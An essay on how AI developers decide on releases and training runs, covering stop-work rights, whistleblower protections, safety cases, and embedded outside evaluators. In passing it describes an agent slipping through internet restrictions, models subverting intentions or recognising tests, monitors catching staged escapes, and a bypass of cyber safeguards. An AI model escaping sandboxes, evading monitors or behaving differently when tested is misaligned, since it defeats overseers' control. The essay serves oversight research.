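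Limiting each approver to one subject can leave gaps, because a combination of abilities that no specialist assesses may make a model dangerous. One approver should therefore look for dangers that the others' subjects don't cover. This role requires broad technical knowledge, so the company should not assign it by default to whoever has no subject.

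## Rights to stop, object and escalate for staff who do not approve

Someone who should not approve a release may still be the first to notice a problem with it. For example, an engineer who cannot judge a biological safety case may notice that a sandbox is connected to the internet. A company can take her off the list of approvers and still let her stop the work until somebody has checked, object on the record, or escalate the concern over her manager's head.

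Many more people can hold the rights to stop, object and escalate than can sensibly hold the authority to approve. A stop is usually short and others can reverse it, whereas a release may be impossible to take back. Noticing one fault also takes much less knowledge than judging a whole model. Both arguments have exceptions.

### When a stop is cheap and when it isn't

Suppose an employee suspects a flaw that would do $1 billion of damage to outsiders. Pausing work for a day so a specialist can check would cost the company $2 million. If the specialist can reliably recognise the flaw, the pause is worthwhile when the employee has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being right. If the employee could only veto the product permanently, at a loss of $500 million, she would need at least a 50% chance of being right.

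A person may need to know very little to give a useful warning, as a case from aviation shows. In 2017 an Air Canada flight lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were standing. A United Airlines crew said on the open radio channel that the plane was heading for the taxiway, and the controller told the Air Canada pilots to abort the landing (exchange reproduced in Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025, *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*). The United crew did not need to know why the other pilots had made the mistake.

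Other faults, such as a wrong dose in a laboratory plan, are visible only to a specialist, so giving everyone the right to stop work adds little protection against them.

Stopping can also create dangers. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes repair crews at a water utility who disliked leaving a job once they had dug down to a pipe. An open hole is a hazard to the public, and if the crew fills it in, the next crew has to dig it again.

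A training run is easier to interrupt than a model in public use, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can resume from the latest. Hospitals and businesses may depend on a model in public use, and if it is helping to detect cyberattacks, switching it off removes a defence. Once a developer has published the files that make up a model, it can't stop others from using them. A company should therefore work out beforehand how to stop each system safely, for instance by cutting off a model's tools while leaving its monitors running.

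### Stop-work authority and Toyota's cord

Many hazardous industries give workers the right to stop unsafe work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* defines it as permission for any employee, at any level, to halt a job when a hazardous situation appears imminent. An investigation must follow. *Stop Work Authority Roles & Responsibilities*, a policy of the American contractor J.J. White, gives subcontractors the same duty to stop unsafe work as employees. Supervisors must honour the request and work to resolve the problem before operations resume, so the decision to restart is mainly theirs.

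The best-known example of a right to stop work is the cord above the assembly line in Toyota's factories. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's own account. Any worker who notices something abnormal can pull the cord, which lights a numbered lamp, and a supervisor hurries to help. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", where workers have finished one complete job, and stops there only if the worker and the supervisor haven't solved the problem. They have roughly 5 to 30 seconds to do so, according to a later article on Lean Blog (2026). If the line does stop, buffers between its sections keep the other sections running, as Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) explains.

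Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pull the cord routinely. Lean Blog (2007) quoted a figure of 2,000 pulls a week, while Gemba Academy, a training company, took a figure of 5,000 a day from the plant's virtual tour. The sources may have counted different things.

The short delay and the supervisor make this possible. If 5,000 pulls a day each stopped a single line for even ten seconds, the line would stand still for almost 14 hours. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it gave 1,000 employees the right to stop a training run. If each of them raised one mistaken alarm every two years, the company would have about two per working day. If each alarm halted the run for a day, the work would end. If a competent person could clear each alarm in half an hour, the run would lose an hour a day. How widely a company can share the right to stop therefore depends on how quickly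 it can answer alarms.

A worker who pulls the andon cord takes a small personal risk. The lamp shows her station number and her supervisor comes over at once, whereas the harm from keeping quiet comes later and falls on somebody else. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, therefore argues that the supervisor's reaction decides whether people use the cord, especially when a worker has just been wrong twice in a row. In 2014 he described the team leaders at Toyota's San Antonio plant as "helping, not yelling". When no lamp is lit, team leaders should be investigating what caused the earlier calls, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026).

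### How often workers use such rights

Few workplaces seem to match this. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011) reports an anonymous online survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. While 97 percent said their company had a policy allowing them to stop unsafe work, they intervened in only 39 percent of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

Asked why they stayed silent, 24.6 percent said the other person would become defensive or angry, and 19.8 percent said it would make no difference. People did react defensively to 27 percent of interventions and angrily to 16 percent, and in about a fifth of cases they carried on anyway. Respondents did not name discouragement by their supervisors as a main reason for staying silent.

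These figures rely on people's memories of their own behaviour, and the researchers work for a firm that sells training, whose business is helped by their conclusion that workers lack the skill to intervene. But other research also found that fear and a sense of futility keep people quiet. *The effects of psychological safety and employee voice behavior* cites Bienefeld and Grote, who found that flight attendants kept quiet mainly because they feared punishment, thought speaking up was pointless, or did not want to damage relationships.

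At the water utility, by contrast, Havinga and colleagues found that stopping work was routine. One of them spent three months in the organisation and rode along with six repair crews. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it back to the office that assigned the work. Workers who travelled alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. They didn't have to justify this, and nobody thought less of them for it. They hardly regarded it as a safety decision, since they were choosing the best way to get the job done, which often meant leaving it to a crew with better equipment.

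The official procedures had much less effect. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Crews ignored requirements they thought no crew could meet, because the next crew would face the same conditions.

These stops come from one organisation, and many had more to do with tools or working hours than with danger. The contrast with the survey is still useful. Handing a job back to an office is presumably easier than telling a colleague that he is working unsafely. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, reached a compatible conclusion from ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, which was that whether workers stop depends on social and technical circumstances as well as on their own willingness.

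An AI developer could apply this by letting a researcher return a doubtful training job to a review queue, with a note on what it needs, without having to accuse its owner of recklessness. The queue would need people who could fix the problem, or staff would learn, as the water crews did, that stopping changes nothing.

### From the right-to-warn letter to the law

Staff at AI companies have gained more rights to report dangers than to stop work. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter came shortly after the discovery that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company.

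The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them enough, because they cover illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to drop agreements that banned criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, and for protection from retaliation if they went public after other channels had failed.

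California's SB 53 has since met part of this demand. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, bars a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee can report the danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues.

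The protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is limited to certain employees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices the danger may not be covered, although a wide right to object makes sense for someone in her position.

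An employee has more protection if the company has broken a rule. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, note that California protects any employee in the state who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so this protection also covers reports that a company has breached its framework. If a framework promises a safety review before each release and executives skip it, a receptionist who finds out is protected if she reports it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these protections apply only to people employed under California law.

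A report to an outside authority requires "reasonable cause", which may deter staff who cannot tell whether their evidence is strong enough. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* reports that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who advised signatories of the 2024 letter, would have preferred "good faith". That lower standard applies only to the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses.

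Those intervals are too long for a release decision. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after concluding that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A covered employee who used the channel on the first of those days might not have received her first update until after the launch, and the directors might not have seen her report for another two months.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to leave room for challenges to risk decisions, keep channels open for raising concerns, and remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks. Kodama and Chen add that staff with contracts under EU law were due to gain enforceable protection in August 2026, and that the European AI Office has an online reporting tool.

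According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's 2025 policy provided anonymous channels to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board, and prohibited non-disparagement clauses that might discourage staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI let employees read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, within the limits of confidentiality, which matters because staff can hardly object to recommendations they haven't seen. It also promised to track and investigate reports under its Raising Concerns Policy. xAI's framework said employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks mentioned neither reporting channels nor retaliation, though the companies may have covered both in other documents.

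Much of what was requested in the 2024 letter now exists in some form. The biggest gap is protection for going public, because SB 53 does not include journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures. SB 53 also does not give anyone a right to stop work. None of the frameworks that the Future of Life Institute compares gives that right to staff in general or requires the company to show dissenting opinions to the person who approves a release.

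### What if leaders ignore the objection?

A sceptic could say that these rights don't matter if the chief executive can read an objection and launch anyway, and there is good evidence for this worry. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) studied transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents. Assistants marked each remark that raised a hazard, then classified the responses in the next three turns of conversation. Crew members had spoken up in all but two accidents. In 33 accidents their colleagues repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns, and crews listened less well to junior members than to captains.

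The study includes only accidents, so it cannot show how many crashes speaking up has prevented. Poor listening was not always the problem either, since in 82 of the accidents the crew responded well throughout, sometimes to a fault that nobody could have repaired in the air. But a right to speak is clearly not enough. In the doctoral thesis *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) examined 412 incidents and found that good responses to concerns helped teams regain an accurate picture of their situation, which made the outcomes less severe.

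A good response deals with what the person noticed, even if it rejects their conclusion. As Pandolfo and colleagues point out, a senior doctor should reject a junior doctor's wrong diagnosis. Before the United crew spoke up in 2017, the Air Canada pilots had asked the controller about lights they could see on what they thought was the runway. He replied that they were cleared to land and that no one else was on the runway. This was true, but it did not explain the lights, and the pilots carried on towards the taxiway.

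A sensible minimum would be for AI developers to answer each serious objection in writing. The answer should state what the employee observed, what the company checked, and why the work can go ahead. The company should attach the objection and the answer to the safety report, so that the approver reads the objection in the employee's own words. On the evening before the Challenger launch, such a rule would have put the engineers' objection in front of Jesse Moore. A written record also makes it harder for executives to claim later that they did not know. That could backfire if lawyers advise staff not to write things down, which is a reason to let employees file objections without a manager's permission.

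When staff object, someone outside the project who can understand the objection should answer it. Government offices that receive reports also need people who can understand them. The California Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

If work continues while an objection is under review, the answer may come too late. NASA's managers can proceed "at risk" while a formal dissent moves up the hierarchy. That may be tolerable for a design choice that engineers can change later, but it makes no sense for publishing a model's files, which cannot be undone. An AI developer could instead pause any irreversible step until the reviewer replies, with a deadline of perhaps two days. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the question would go to the next level up and the pause would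 continue.

The pause needs limits too, because anyone who could renew it indefinitely would have a veto, and a veto held by someone who lacks the knowledge to judge mostly blocks safe models. Once the reviewer has answered, the same objection should not trigger another pause unless the employee brings new evidence. She could still escalate the objection to the board.

A chief executive could still wait two days, receive a critical answer and launch anyway. But he would be overruling a named reviewer in writing, in a document that the board and perhaps a court could read. If the company's published framework included this procedure, skipping it would also be a violation that any employee in California could report.

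## Bringing knowledge to the people who decide

A chief executive who overrules a safety reviewer in writing still has to understand the reviewer's judgment, and so does a board member who reads the exchange later. An alternative to moving authority to the experts is to give executives and directors better documents, better advisers, or reports from outsiders who have examined the evidence themselves.

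### Claim, argument and evidence

The best-known document of this kind is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. A safety case contains a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Readers who are given only test results have to work out that argument themselves.

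Suppose a developer wants to start a large reinforcement learning run and claims that the model will not affect any computer outside the company. It argues that the model would have to get past three barriers, each of which would very probably stop it. The evidence in the table is invented, but the barriers resemble those OpenAI describes. OpenAI trains models in sandboxes on a network without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

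| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a non-specialist could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot leave its sandbox | Earlier models attacked the sandbox for two weeks and failed | Will the new model be better at this than the attackers were? |
| Outside the sandbox, it still cannot reach the internet | Engineers tested every permitted connection | Who checked that the list of connections was complete? |
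| Staff would stop it before it got any further | Monitors caught 99 of 100 staged escapes | Who designed the staged escapes? |

Incomplete lists of connections are a problem. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz discusses a September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

A non-specialist can also examine the argument. If each barrier has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model obtains an administrator's password that gets it past every barrier. The total risk is then slightly more than 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times the figure in the safety case. An approver without training in computer security can ask whether one fault could defeat all three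 barriers, though she needs a specialist to tell her whether the answer is right.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI wants to require documentation before frontier training runs continue, ideally in the form of a full safety case. In its September 2026 guidelines, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unplanned ways at each new level of capability.

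Some of the guidelines would make a safety case easier for a non-specialist to use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes tamper-proof storage for records of what agents did, and thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested. If a threshold is fixed in advance, an approver can see whether the model crossed it without interpreting a raw score. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

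Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists these leaders as the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. By contrast, the Preparedness Framework leaves deployment decisions to the chief executive or a designee.

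People in these three posts could probably judge much of a safety case themselves, so the proposal also moves some authority to people with the relevant knowledge. But if all three rely on the same document, an omission can mislead all of them, and the head of research may want the run to go ahead. Mowshowitz, who has long wanted many veto points, would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

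By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Public accounts do not make clear whether the chief executive can overrule one of the new vetoes, or whether anyone outside management must read a safety case before a run starts.

OpenAI has since suggested a wider version. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a capability threshold. They left open how to enforce this and what part governments would play, so it is not yet clear who would judge the demonstration. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify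 them. An approver who relied on such figures would depend on the developer to tell her when a model had crossed a threshold.

### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft is a warning about safety cases that nobody reads critically. On September 2, 2006, the plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct.

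Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, examined the Nimrod's safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on it. A project team at the Ministry of Defence was the customer and was supposed to approve it, while QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to check it as the independent adviser.

BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was among them. Haddon-Cave found that at meetings in 2004 the company misleadingly implied that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. The project team, which had given the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable".

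The safety case could have saved the aircraft if somebody had pursued its entry on the part that later caused the fire. Haddon-Cave thought nobody did partly because people assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of service. Writing the safety case came to mean documenting what they already believed.

Much of the necessary scrutiny required no knowledge of aircraft. Anyone who had opened the reports and counted the unresolved hazards could have asked why the company was presenting the work as finished. An AI developer could make such scrutiny easier by putting the number of unresolved hazards, and the name of the person responsible for each, on the first page of every safety case. Haddon-Cave similarly recommended that the armed forces use short documents in plain language, written in-house by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases".

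### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also points out that there is little evidence on whether safety cases work.

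Simple arithmetic shows how much confirmation bias can matter to an approver. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and a skilled team can write a convincing safety case for 95 percent of safe models and 60 percent of unsafe ones. After reading a convincing case, the approver should still put the chance that the model is unsafe at:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

The approver started with an estimate of 10 percent that the model was unsafe, so reading a safety case of several hundred pages has changed her estimate only a little. Suppose a second team attacks every safety case, and afterwards only 20 percent of the unsafe models still have a convincing one, compared with 90 percent of the safe models. The chance that a model with a convincing case is unsafe then falls to about 2.4 percent. A safety case is more useful to the approver when it would have been harder to write for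 a dangerous model.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that people bring confirmation bias to every format. An engineer filling in a checklist may be just as biased, and a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. *Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) goes further and asks safety case writers to look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail, and to record how they resolved each one. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that reviewers also consider a risk case that argues the opposite side.

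OpenAI's guidelines include a version of this, calling for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a run has gone badly wrong and explain what probably caused it. How useful these are will depend on who writes them. The team behind the run knows its weak points best but wants it to go ahead, while critics from another department may have to work from the team's own summary.

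These replies answer much of Leveson's objection, but only if the critics have real access and time. They are especially useful to a non-specialist, who may not know enough to think of the objections herself if she reads only the argument in favour. With a risk case beside it, she can check whether the authors answered each objection or avoided it.

### Advice that is hard to ignore

An approver who has questions after reading a safety case can have expert advisers put them to the people who wrote it. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group for this, and also planned a Frontier Risk Council to bring in experienced outside security practitioners, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*.

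*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies to oversee how a company uses models internally. An internal deployment team would provide technical oversight, and an internal deployment oversight board would sit above it. The division makes sense because staff may use a model for months before its release, and its access to company systems can grow gradually. A technical team can follow these changes day to day. A board that meets less often can ask whether the company would have agreed to all of them if someone had proposed them together at the start.

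The board would need members who understood the team's reports and whom the executives could not easily replace. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the leadership they advise.

British government departments have a procedure that makes advice harder to ignore. *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook on public spending, requires a department's senior official to object if a minister wants to spend money in a way that breaches standards such as value for money. The minister can still go ahead, but only by giving the official a written direction. The official sends it to the government's auditor, who informs a committee of Parliament, and the department normally publishes it.

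An AI developer could copy most of this. A chief executive who rejected the advisers' recommendation would have to explain why in writing, and say whether he disputes their estimate of the risk or accepts the estimate but thinks the risk is worth taking. Deciding to take a risk is part of his job. If he disputes the estimate, he should have to cite evidence, and a non-specialist on the board could check whether he had.

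Publication would let outside experts judge the chief executive's reasons, including some the company would never have hired. But some details would help attackers, and advisers who expect to be quoted may word their advice more cautiously. A company could disclose that its chief executive had overruled his advisers and briefly explain why, while keeping the technical evidence private for a time.

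Direct access to the board matters most when a decision is urgent. The advisers should be able to send their opinion to the directors before the launch without going through the chief executive. In the Challenger case, a concern didn't reach the people in charge because one manager decided not to pass it on. Direct access works only if the directors have time to read what they receive and someone independent to explain it.

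### The four assessors at OpenAI

Advisers whom a company employs or appoints may still depend on it. Outside assessors depend on it less but have often seen too little. Until recently, they usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's monitors and procedures, though many risks depend on these as much as on the model.

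In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had promised independent assessments of its safety controls. The table lists the main terms, most of which Mowshowitz collected from the announcements.

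| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Saved versions of the model and records of training, tests and monitoring for that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
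| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | Six weeks; selected models, test results, safety case documents and researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What do the internal workings of a model reveal about problems during training? | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own analysis software | Lessons as the work progresses; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

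Apollo's work shows how an assessor could help someone reading a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Suppose Apollo supported every claim except the one about reasoning. A non-specialist could then see that models might have attempted subversion without anyone noticing, even if no attempts were recorded.

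The terms partly protect Apollo's independence. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that.

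### Short of the September pledge

Many safety researchers think the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, adds that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This makes it hard for employees who are not on the list to raise a concern with Apollo in confidence.

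Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed saw the terms as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices, but objects that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

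OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list. The new terms improve on an earlier pilot. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, and the researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the two organisations could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

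The critics are right about the pledge. An employee can usually follow a problem from one team to another, whereas these assessors must stay within a scope agreed in advance. UA.News reports that Apollo, which had argued for employee-equivalent access in September, called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. That description seems fair, provided the pilot leads to further progress.

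### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic has moved closer to keeping its own promise. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. The team has office space, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

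METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic may redact only material in narrow categories set beforehand, and that METR can publicly object if it thinks a redaction goes too far. METR does not see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the same evaluators may work for its competitors, but says it tries to share it when it really matters to an assessment.

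So far only METR has these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. A board member who reads "independently evaluated" should ask which tier the evaluator was in.

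Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

### No right to block

Assessors at both companies advise and publish, but the announced terms don't give them the right to block a training run or a release. The companies' executives and boards still make those decisions.

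Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round all the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before the release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that such testing has limited value when a company has no duty to listen, and that developers should not make release decisions themselves.

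Giving assessors a right to block would stop executives from ignoring the evidence. But assessors would then have to decide which risks are worth bearing, and METR and Apollo have no more of a public mandate to do that than OpenAI does. A company that chooses its own assessors might also avoid the strict ones. A narrower right would fit the assessors' knowledge better. They could certify whether the company had given them enough access to check a particular claim, and an approver could not count the claim as established without that certificate.

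The knowledge also has to arrive before the decision. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, but OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its cyber warning about the model. A report that arrives after a launch can inform the public and the next decision, but it can't help the person approving that launch. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, is to include information on how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions, so it may show whether the knowledge reaches the people who decide.

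Outside assessors also have limits. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

### What the approver still has to know

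With all of this, an approver can see where an argument is incomplete much more easily than where it is mistaken. Anyone could have counted the Nimrod's unresolved hazards, but a reader needed some idea of where leaking fuel would run and how hot the duct became to see that the fire hazard was not "tolerable".

Suppose the safety case for an AI model includes 10,000 tests with no attempts at subversion. If the tests are independent and the model behaves the same way elsewhere, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate of such attempts is below about 3 in 10,000. The advisers recommend approval, and an outside assessor confirms the count. But the assessor also mentions, deep in an appendix, that the model often recognised when it was being tested. The tests may therefore reveal very little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

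Goldman's indirect evidence would not help the approver much here, because the experts agree, their credentials are good and the assessor has no stake in the launch. The approver has to know already that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. She needs to ask how the team ruled this out, and to understand enough of the answer to tell whether they did, but she doesn't need to know how to design a better test.
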